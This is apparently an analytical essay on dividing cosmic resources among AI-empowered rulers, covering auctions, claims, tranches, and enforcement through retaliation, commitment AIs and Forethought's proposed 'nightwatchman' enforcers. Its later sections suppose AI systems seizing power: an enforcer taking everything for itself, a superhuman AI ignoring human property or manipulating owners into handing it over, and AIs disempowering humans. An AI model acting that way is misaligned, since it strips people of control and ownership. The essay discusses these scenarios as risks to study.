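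*Dos Capital* examines a scenario in which the most successful investors end up owning galaxies. It lists the assumptions this requires, including that AI and robots replace all labour, humans remain the main owners of capital, and property claims of any size are respected forever. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence and attributes it to a "huge lack of imagination". If that is right, a clique's auction would settle ownership only to the extent that the rulers could make one another honour the result.

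An auction among rulers would largely reproduce the existing distribution of wealth. If the linear ruler had $300 trillion, the saturated ruler $175 trillion and the weak ruler $25 trillion, and all three spent everything on galaxies, they would get 60%, 35% and 5% of the stock. But the saturated ruler would stop buying at 20 million galaxies, and the price would fall by about a third. The linear ruler would then get 18.4 billion galaxies and the weak ruler 1.5 billion, while the saturated ruler would keep nearly all of their money.

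An auction also needs a seller. If the rulers already own the stars jointly, they are paying one another, so how they divide the proceeds also matters. If they divided the proceeds equally, the weak ruler would get back more than four times what they had paid, while the linear ruler would get back only about a third of what they had paid. The linear ruler would probably want to divide the proceeds in proportion to each ruler's power.

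### The space proposals in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, includes several proposals for dividing space. The project presents its scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team moved its discussion of galaxy auctions to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find the subject too strange.

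The epilogue describes a broad distribution of claims to space, which people could trade for assets on Earth. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, but calls even this somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests distributing 10% of the stock now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The epilogue would reserve 10% of resources for people who had behaved altruistically and would guarantee universal rights, however little a person owned. According to Forethought, the supplement also suggests protecting property by having each probe carry an AI to enforce the rules.

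The forecasters don't simply divide space by power because people who expected bargaining power to determine their shares would spend the years of rapid AI progress competing for position rather than working together to reduce the danger. But tradable claims also favour people who start out rich. The forecasters accept in the epilogue that some people would buy up others' galaxies and that wealth from before advanced AI would shape who owned the cosmos, although even the poorest would be rich by the standards of 2026.

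Under the plan, the linear ruler would want to trade, the saturated ruler would be happy to sell, and the weak ruler would benefit most from starting with an equal claim. The reward for altruism would be hard to use in a clique, because the rulers would have to judge one another and ten percent of the stock, or two billion galaxies, is a strong reason to pretend to be generous.

Universal rights would matter most to people outside the clique, who would have little power to insist on them. In the scenario, other countries get a share of AI-generated wealth and limited influence over the US–China agreement. *Introducing Plan A* calls this "a nice gesture" and says it isn't strictly necessary, since those countries could do little with AI on their own.

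### Would tradable claims stay equal?

The main objection to tradable claims is that they could make present inequality permanent. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could support about a thousand times as many years of thought. On this view, someone with one galaxy would live a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand, just because they were less rich when advanced AI arrived. The prospect could also encourage people to take reckless risks to get rich before the division.

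The argument about lifespans applies mainly to people who want to think faster or run many copies of themselves, because one star could power a single human brain for an extremely long time.

In Russia's voucher privatisation, which had a similar design, most people sold their equal claims cheaply and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Hardship partly explains the low prices. Someone who needs money so badly that a dollar now is worth two next year will value a claim that pays out in ten years at about a thousandth of its payout.

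People in *AI 2040* would be under much less pressure to sell. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario includes a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. But claims could become just as concentrated without hardship or ignorance. Suppose everyone starts with 2.5 galaxies and one person in a thousand has linear wants. If the others all prefer something on Earth and sell, the buyers end up with 2,500 galaxies each. The Russian example shows that equal claims may not stay equal if people can sell them, but not whether rich, well-advised sellers would regret selling.

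A weak ruler would have good advice too, but might sell under threat. A stronger ruler could demand the weak ruler's galaxies for a token price and call it a voluntary trade.

### Shares that nobody can sell

One remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that their owners can't sell them, borrow against them or grant thousand-year leases on them. Many countries similarly ban the sale of organs, and American law prevents people from signing away their Social Security benefits. The owner of a distant galaxy could still mine it and send the output home.

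The weak ruler might welcome a ban on sales, because nobody could force them into a sale that the agreement didn't recognise. The linear ruler would oppose it. The saturated ruler would be left with billions of unwanted galaxies and no way to trade them. A ban wouldn't prevent conquest, and some critics doubt that any limit on sales would be enough, because people who own more can use their wealth to change the laws in their favour.

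Equal shares also give rulers a reason to copy themselves. If five rulers agreed to divide the stock equally per person, and one made four copies of themselves before the division, that ruler and their copies would receive five of the nine shares, or 56%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same problem with voting. One of their solutions is to divide the original's vote between the original and the copy, so that each "clan" has the same total influence however large it becomes. Treating a ruler and all their copies as one owner would similarly remove the reward for copying.

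The rulers would still have to decide who counts as a copy. A ruler might create new people who were not copies but reliably shared the ruler's aims, perhaps in secret. Dividing shares among all descendants would remove the advantage of creating such people, but it could leave later generations with very little. If a clan doubled in size every century, each member's share would be about a thousandth of the original after a thousand years.

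### Releasing the stock gradually

Rulers could also leave most of the resources undivided until they knew more. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global agreements explicitly temporary. Spain and Portugal negotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas in haste. *Carving up the future* points out that they finished within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and no agreement that he had found a new continent.

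Tranches would also reduce risk. For two evenly matched rulers with logarithmic utility, a single contest for nearly everything is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 141,000 galaxies. If they instead divide the stock into ten equal tranches and toss a coin for each, each ruler still wins half the stock on average, but has only one chance in 1,024 of winning no tranches. The series is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 9.2 billion galaxies. For two rulers with linear utility, it is worth ten billion, the same as a single coin toss for everything.

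The benefit depends on the odds staying even. If the first winner used the new resources to win every later tranche, the series would be no safer than a single contest. A lead can grow quickly. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that an economy growing at 150% a year would be about nine times the size of one growing at 100% after ten years. Later rounds would therefore need some way to offset earlier winnings. The linear ruler would support such an offset only if they expected to be behind. The saturated ruler would need no more after the first tranche, since even a third of that tranche would be more than 600 million galaxies.

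Another proposal would allocate everything within 1,000 light years of Earth now and each further 1,000-light-year shell later, through a competition or a civic process. The first allocation would cover only a small part of the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across, while the outermost shell would contain about 3,600 galaxies. Half of the stock is more than 13 billion light years away. A saturated ruler who wanted 20 million galaxies would have to wait for more than 1.5 million allocations, unless the shells grew thicker with distance.

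Delay loses few galaxies at first. But if each interval in the tranche scheme were about ten times as long as the last, the ninth tranche would arrive in a billion years, and at the present rate of loss, about 15% of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach by then. The rulers could send probes early to hold those galaxies for later allocation, but whoever controlled the probes might refuse to give up the galaxies.

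Decisions would also take longer as people spread out. Tomasik calculates that a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across, would need 110 million years to receive its most distant representatives and send back a decision. He therefore thinks a deal would be easiest to make before the first probes leave. The parties could assign different regions to different groups, or agree on one mixture of their values and send it everywhere. If every probe carried the same mixture, nobody would gain by settling more than their share.

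### A minimum for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues offer principles for allocation rather than a formula. They argue that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives should benefit, because everyone bears the risk. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger. They also propose "epsilon-magnanimity", a guarantee of resources for values that need only a tiny fraction of a very large stock, as long as the main objection to those values is the resources they would use. A third aim is continuity, which includes avoiding unnecessary concentration of wealth and power.

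A clique that had taken control of everything would already have failed the third test, but it could still meet the first two. If the rulers set aside 0.1% of the stock for eight billion people, each person would have at least 125 million stars, by Ord's lowest estimate. A linear ruler would notice the loss of 20 million galaxies and might refuse if they cared nothing for outsiders. The saturated ruler could provide it all from their unused share without giving up anything they wanted. The weak ruler might support a minimum that also covered rulers who lost power.

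### Three rules for the same three rulers

The following table applies three rules to the rulers introduced at the start. Under division by distance, the saturated and weak rulers each receive 20 million of the nearest galaxies, and the linear ruler receives the rest. Under equal tradable claims, each ruler starts with a third of the stock. The linear ruler then buys all the saturated ruler's unused galaxies in exchange for something other than galaxies.

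| Ruler | Value of the contest | Shares by power | Division by distance | Equal tradable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.8 billion | 12 billion | 19.96 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Saturated | 7 million | 7 billion | 20 million | 20 million |
| Weak | 3 | 1 billion | 20 million | 6.7 billion |

All three rulers would prefer any of these rules to the contest, but they would disagree about which to choose. The linear ruler does best under division by distance, and the weak ruler does best with equal claims. The saturated ruler is equally satisfied by all three rules, so either of the other rulers might win that ruler's support with a small favour.

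The linear ruler accepts equal claims only because the rules allow buying more. To do as well as in the contest, the linear ruler needs at least 62% of the saturated ruler's unused galaxies. If the weak ruler bought half of them, the linear ruler would end up with just under 10 billion galaxies and would rather fight. If nobody could sell, the linear ruler would have only 6.7 billion and would be even more willing to fight. Inalienable shares would protect the weak ruler from a forced sale, but in this case they would also remove the linear ruler's reason to keep the peace.

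The weak ruler therefore has to be careful about insisting on equal claims. If utility is counted from zero at one galaxy, 20 million galaxies give this ruler about 74% of the utility of 6.7 billion, while the contest gives about 5%.

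## Could any division be enforced?

No court or police force could make rulers keep to a division they had agreed on. Suppose two linear rulers each hold 5,000 of the 10,000 units in Forethought's model, and one sees a way to try to seize the rest without using up any resources. Success would give that ruler all 10,000 units, and failure would leave one. The ruler would gain on average by trying if the chance of success were above one half. A logarithmic ruler would need a chance of about 92%, because 5,000 units give 92% of the utility of 10,000. A ruler who wants no more than 1,000 units would have no reason to try.

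A linear ruler gains by breaking the deal whenever their chance of winning everything exceeds their share. A linear ruler with 10% would attack at any chance above 10%, while a logarithmic ruler with the same share would wait for a 75% chance. Fixed shares are supposed to stay the same when power shifts, but between linear rulers such a shift is what makes the agreement worth breaking.

The necessary lead also depends on how much a seizure would destroy. The table assumes that each ruler holds half of the stock, and that a ruler's chance of winning equals their share of the two sides' combined military power.

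| Part of the stock destroyed | When a linear ruler attacks | When a logarithmic ruler attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | With any lead | With 12 times the rival's power |
| 20% | With 1.7 times the rival's power | With 18 times the rival's power |
| 50% | Never | Never |

In the last row, the winner ends up with the same 5,000 units they had before. A ruler who could reliably destroy their own half before losing it would therefore leave an attacker with nothing to gain. Without such a threat, two linear rulers would have to stay almost exactly equal in power.

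### Why the first years are the most dangerous

Staying equal would be hardest while the rulers were still expanding into the Solar System. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and nobody owns it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a leading country could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce still more output. Larger economies may then grow faster than smaller ones. In Forethought's simple model, an economy with starting output *Y*<sub>0</sub> has, after time *t*, an output of

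*Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *k* sets the pace of growth. The next table applies this formula to two rulers who start with 60% and 40% of total output and do not trade.

| Growth of A's output | Growth of B's output over the same time | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 2.9 times | 98% |

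If both economies grew at the same constant rate, A's share would stay at 60%. Under this formula, however, even a ruler who began with 51% would have about 98% after growing a thousandfold. The Sun has enough energy for far more growth than that.

Forethought considers several reasons a leading economy might fail to outgrow the rest of the world. The smaller economies could trade with one another and grow as a single bloc, so the leader would need more than half of the world's output at the start. Followers could also copy the leader's inventions. Forethought finds the second objection fairly convincing and concludes that a leader could outgrow everyone else only by making a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. But it suggests that a small group might make that effort after staging a coup, because obedient AI systems would let the group block sales abroad. Copying might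 be easier within a ruling clique, since the rulers could all have started with the same AI systems.

A majority could also stop trading with a minority, outgrow it, and then split again. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People might not join the first bloc for fear of being excluded from the second.

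Among five equal rulers, three could exclude the other two, and then two of those three could exclude the third. If each of the three is equally likely to be excluded, each has a two-thirds chance of getting half of the stock and a one-third chance of getting almost nothing. A linear ruler would join the three, because this gamble gives a third of the stock on average and an equal share is a fifth. A logarithmic ruler in the 10,000-unit model would value the gamble at about 290 units and would rather keep an equal share of 2,000.

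A race for the Sun's energy might not leave room for a second owner. Forethought asks whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take more than 90% of the Solar System's resources. If it could take only 60%, expansion would make its lead permanent without enlarging it. But self-copying machines favour an early start. If solar collectors doubled every month, a ruler who began six months late would have one sixty-fourth as many as their rival. The rival could also put collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade those farther out.

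A treaty that divided only the galaxies would not help the ruler who lost this race, because the winner could stop anyone else's probes from leaving. The rulers would first have to control how fast each of them expanded near home.

### Balanced growth and retaliation

The rulers could agree to grow in proportion to one another, and to retaliate if one grew too fast. Forethought suggests that the United States could pledge to limit how much power generation it adds each year and keep that pledge, and that China might then do the same. If both also left space resources alone for a while, they would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion.

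Such an arrangement works only if each side can see what the other is building, if no single breach can be decisive, and if both care enough about the future. Suppose that cheating gains a ruler one extra unit a year until the rival notices, after which retaliation costs the cheat two units a year forever. If the rival takes *n* years to notice, and the cheat values next year's units at δ times this year's, cheating does not pay as long as

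δ<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 1/3.

If the rival would notice a violation within a year, even a ruler who cares only half as much about next year as about this one will keep the agreement. If noticing would take ten years, the ruler must care at least 90% as much about next year as about this one.

The calculation breaks down if the extra units let the cheating ruler win outright, because then nobody is left to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger with nuclear weapons. They checked each other's arsenals by satellite and later by on-site inspection, and their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Forethought suggests that rival powers could likewise each leave the other some way to disable its AI systems, so that one side would need a much larger lead before breaking the deal made sense. But this keeps the peace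 only if a ruler can still strike back after being hit. If a first strike could disable everything, mutual vulnerability would make a frightened ruler more likely to attack.

Forethought's main worry is secrecy, because it might be easy to secretly build up the technology that lets one side break away. Even perfect monitoring would not be enough by itself. One critic of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objects that the deal in the scenario mostly reveals what each country is doing. A majority of countries, weighted by bargaining power, then decides whether a risky way of training AI is allowed. The critic argues that real agreements limit what the strong can demand, and that countries would hesitate to sign one that didn't. A weak ruler would have the same objection to a treaty that only revealed how strong each ruler was.

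### Agreements that expire

Rulers who distrust a permanent treaty could agree on a short one and renegotiate later. The Antarctic Treaty froze seven countries' territorial claims and let the parties inspect one another's bases. Any party could call for a review after 30 years, but none did. Forethought also gives the example of Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites. The countries that created it began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

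The weakness of a temporary deal is that the parties race to arm before it expires. When the Antarctic review date passed quietly, mining there was still impractical, so no country had much to gain by preparing for a struggle. Rulers whose agreement on the Sun's energy was about to lapse would have far more to gain by preparing.

A known final date also undermines the threat of retaliation. In the last year, neither ruler has any future cooperation to lose, so each expects the other to cheat. If both will cheat then anyway, neither gains by complying the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The rulers could avoid this by keeping the old terms in force until they agreed on new ones. But then whoever preferred the old terms could refuse to negotiate, and the temporary deal would become permanent.

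### AI systems that bind their builders

Threats of retaliation can fail because carrying them out helps nobody once the damage is done. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to make a nuclear response possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Forethought suggests that AI systems could make more measured commitments, retaliating in proportion to the breach even if their owners no longer wanted them to.

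A ruler could also install an AI system that would damage the ruler's own territory if they broke the deal. Suppose a ruler with half of the stock is certain to win if they attack, and the system destroys everything they own if it detects the breach. A linear ruler will keep the deal only if the system has at least a 50% chance of detecting it. A logarithmic ruler is more cautious, so an 8% chance is enough if they would be left with one unit out of 10,000.

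Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how AI could make a treaty last indefinitely. The parties would train an AI to understand the treaty and aim to enforce it. Every military and police robot would obey the treaty and prevent anyone from building robots that didn't. The parties would store copies of the AI in many places, so no single accident could destroy it. They could also occasionally reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the Constitution.

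For this to work, each ruler must be able to confirm that all of the others' military AI systems really serve the treaty. Forethought thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's aims from its internal workings. Inspectors could still miss robots that a ruler had hidden. The scheme is also especially demanding for these rulers, because they rule through AI systems that obey them alone. To make a promise that others could believe, each would have to give up part of the obedience that put them in power.

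### A joint enforcer, or a merger

The rulers could jointly build a separate army, under an AI that enforced the deal, instead of binding themselves individually. Forethought notes that a world police force has never been feasible, partly because any force strong enough to restrain great powers would become what political rivals most wanted to control. An AI enforcer might avoid this problem if the parties had designed it together, could check its aims and could make it tamper-proof.

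The enforcer would also have to keep growing. Suppose one ruler becomes ten times as strong as the other and would destroy nothing by attacking. The enforcer must then be at least nine times as strong as the weaker ruler to keep the stronger ruler's chance of beating them both together no better than even. If the stronger ruler's lead later grows to a hundredfold, the enforcer must be at least 99 times as strong as the weaker ruler. An enforcer that was strong enough when the rulers signed the deal could soon be too weak, unless the deal gave it a share of all new resources.

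A merger is a less dramatic option. Members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policies, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to become too dependent on one another to fight. Great powers could develop their most advanced AI together, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed. Rulers might, for example, share a single set of chip factories.

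The protection lasts only while separating would cause a serious loss, and rapid growth lets an economy recover from that loss quickly. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. A ruler who expected to dominate the others afterwards might well accept a setback that short.

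Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these methods could enforce a deal between great powers, though it is more hopeful than not. The methods can support one another. Shared factories would make it harder to arm in secret, and balanced growth would keep a joint enforcer from falling behind. But leaders might find the most promising AI-based methods too strange or untested to rely on, especially since they would have to adopt them early.

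### Distance protects owners and cheats

Once the rulers had settled distant galaxies, conquest might become much harder because defenders would have the advantage (defence dominance). A defender could draw on the energy and matter of a whole galaxy and repair damage on the spot, while an attacker would have to send everything across millions of light years, using information that was already millions of years old.

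Suppose that conquering one galaxy uses up five galaxies' worth of resources. A ruler with ten billion galaxies could easily overwhelm a single target, but would be four galaxies poorer afterwards. A linear ruler who cared only about the number of galaxies they held would therefore leave even a much weaker neighbour alone, so a settled division could last without a treaty. *Persistent Path-Dependence* mentions that defence dominance could preserve a balance of power permanently.

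The protection is incomplete. A ruler who attacked from fear or hatred might not care about the losses. A colony that had just arrived would have had no time to build defences, so rivals might still fight over the frontier. Some undiscovered weapon might favour attackers.

Defence dominance also protects people who break other kinds of promises. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to create as much happiness as possible, which Andy values, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running copies of Earl may look like computers doing something else. If Earl learns after two million years that Andy has been cheating, he can stop creating happiness, but Andy has already had two million years of it.

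If the gains and penalties were the same as in the earlier example of cheating, a two-million-year delay would mean that Andy kept the deal only if he discounted the future by less than about 0.00005% a year. Even if he were that patient, somebody would have to punish him if he cheated. The owners of nearby galaxies might prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to others.

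Distant enforcement matters most for rulers who want to trade or pool resources for a shared good. Rulers who only want to be left alone in their own galaxies need it much less.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Since punishment would arrive too late, Forethought proposed in August 2026 that every probe leaving the Solar System should carry an enforcer, a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does little else. The plan expands the brief suggestion in the AI Futures Project's space supplement.

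The nightwatchman would stay powerful enough to overrule anyone in its colony by monitoring industrial growth and making sure that any new superintelligent AI either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. Every probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked, and could ask the nightwatchman to enforce their contracts with people elsewhere. For example, Earl's nightwatchman and Andy's could each check that the local side of the bargain was being kept. Forethought also raises the possibility of taxes to pay for research or defence against aliens.

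The most important rule between rulers would be the one protecting property. A ruler who wanted to seize a neighbour's galaxy would have to defeat the nightwatchman at home before launching any ships. The nightwatchmen could also enforce limits on wasteful races for unclaimed galaxies.

Forethought is at least as concerned about harms that defence dominance cannot stop. A colony might trigger vacuum decay, if physics allows it, or create enormous suffering. Such colonies could be extremely rare and still be almost certain to appear somewhere. If each of 20 billion galaxies had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of producing one, the average number would be 20, and the chance of having none would be about two in a billion. Colonies might vary less than this example assumes if they belonged to a few rulers whose AI systems never drifted from their instructions, but the danger would then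 depend on those instructions.

Forethought raises several objections to its own proposal. First, it could lock in bad rules. If the rules are too broad and too hard to change, they could prevent moral and social progress for billions of years. If they are too narrow or too easy to change, colonists will find loopholes or rewrite them. Forethought would therefore delay expansion until people had thought carefully about the rules, and let legitimate authorities send updates afterwards.

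Letting a ruling clique update the rules would reopen the problem of coalitions. If three rulers out of five could change the rules, they could vote to take the other two's galaxies, and the nightwatchmen would enforce the seizure. If changes needed all five, any one ruler could stop a mistake from being corrected. Updates would also take millions of years to reach even the nearest large galaxies, so different places would enforce different versions of the rules.

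A second problem is that identical nightwatchmen could share a flaw. Using several designs would make it less likely that all of them failed, but more likely that at least one did. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design everywhere, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen fail. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the galaxies, there is about a 10% chance that at least one design fails, but almost no chance that they all do.

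Whether ten designs are better than one depends on how much a single failure can destroy. If a failure loses only the galaxies that the faulty design guards, the average loss is 1% with one design or ten. A linear ruler would then be indifferent, while a logarithmic ruler would prefer ten designs. If a single rogue colony could destroy everything, both would prefer one design.

The third objection is surveillance. A nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial site in its star system for superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to disable it. Some people would consider this a serious loss of freedom or privacy, however good the rules were. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies so far that a disaster in one could not reach another. Most lives might come after that point, but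 nothing would then stop a galaxy's inhabitants from causing great suffering inside it.

A reader of Forethought's proposal suggests testing how people handle more resources before anyone leaves the Solar System. Each person's holdings would grow tenfold, everyone would look at what had gone wrong, and then the holdings would grow tenfold again. About 13 of these steps separate humanity's present energy supply from the Sun's total output, so people would gain a good deal of experience. But the test would not show how colonies behave millions of light years apart, and the balance of power among the rulers would have to hold throughout the period when a small lead is most dangerous.

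### Would rulers trust an enforcer stronger than themselves?

Any enforcer that can stop the strongest ruler can also depose that ruler. So whether the rulers accept an enforcer depends on how likely they think it is to turn against them, and on what would happen without it.

Suppose that two evenly matched rulers can either fight for the stock, using up a fifth of it, or take equal shares under an enforcer that might seize everything for itself. A linear ruler will accept the enforcer if the risk of a seizure is below 20%, and a logarithmic ruler will accept it if the risk is below about 47%. If fighting used up nothing, the logarithmic ruler would still accept a risk of up to 46%, but the linear ruler would refuse even a tiny one. Linear rulers are therefore the hardest to persuade to build an enforcer, although they most need one to hold them to a deal.

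Rulers would also worry that one of them, with better engineers, could hide a flaw in the enforcer that the others' engineers would miss, and use it to take control later. Forethought would not trust any present government with the surveillance that a nightwatchman needs. It would support the plan only if future developers could prove that an AI will enforce a narrow set of rules and do nothing else, and it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees of this. Rulers could reasonably set the same condition. They would need to meet it before the balance of power between them shifted, because a ruler who was certain to win would gain nothing from an honest enforcer.

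People outside the clique might have more to fear from an enforcer that worked perfectly. Today, dictators die and their successors often change course. Forethought imagines a Stalin who could train an AI to imitate him and put copies of it in every important post. Without outside interference, his regime could have lasted indefinitely. An enforcer that protected five rulers' shares forever might keep the peace between them, but it could also make their joint rule just as permanent.

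### Would anyone respect the claims?

All these schemes assume that AI systems will uphold human agreements. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* notes that some people reject this assumption, and refers readers to *On Owning Galaxies*. The sceptics argue that property has always depended on force. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had the stronger army. A superhuman AI would have even less reason to respect an entry in a human database, and it could probably persuade the owners to sign everything away if it wanted to stay within the law. Several such AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid damaging fights, but that arrangement would not include humans. Even an AI that cared deeply about people might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

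Defenders of property reply that developers may succeed in making AI follow instructions. Politicians and company owners could then tell it to keep the existing legal system running, and most of them would be rich enough to want that. A more modest reply, which suits a ruling clique better, is that a few people who jointly controlled an obedient AI would need some way to divide what it could do for them, and a simple way would be to give each person a region to use as they liked. These regions need not match who owned shares or land beforehand. The sceptics doubt that even this would be stable, because any member who gained sole control of the AI could use it to get rid of the others.

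If AI systems have aims of their own, rulers might have to bargain with them as well as with each other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to argue that humans and AI systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other, whatever the other does. The article recommends letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides would profit from many small exchanges over a long time. It argues that a simple right not to be mistreated would help much less. But rulers would need something to offer in trade, and if AI systems already did all the work and ran all the armies, their nominal owners might have very little.

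Claims can sometimes survive without any law behind them. Biologists explain why many animals respect one another's territory with a model called the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals want something worth *V*, and whoever loses a fight over it also suffers an injury that costs *C*. Suppose that all animals fight for what they already hold and retreat from what others hold. If each is the holder half the time, it gets *V*/2 on average. An animal that always fights gets *V* when it is the holder, because the other retreats, and an average of (*V* − *C*)/2 when it is not. Its overall average is

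3*V*/4 − *C*/4,

which is less than *V*/2 only if *C* is greater than *V*.

Rulers can therefore keep respecting possession when they would lose more from a defeat than they would gain from a victory. This would be true of a distant galaxy if a failed attack on it wasted five galaxies' worth of resources. The division is less secure when two linear rulers each hold half of the Solar System. An attacker risks its own half to gain the other, so the possible loss, *C*, equals the possible gain, *V*, and even a slight advantage from striking first would make attacking worthwhile.
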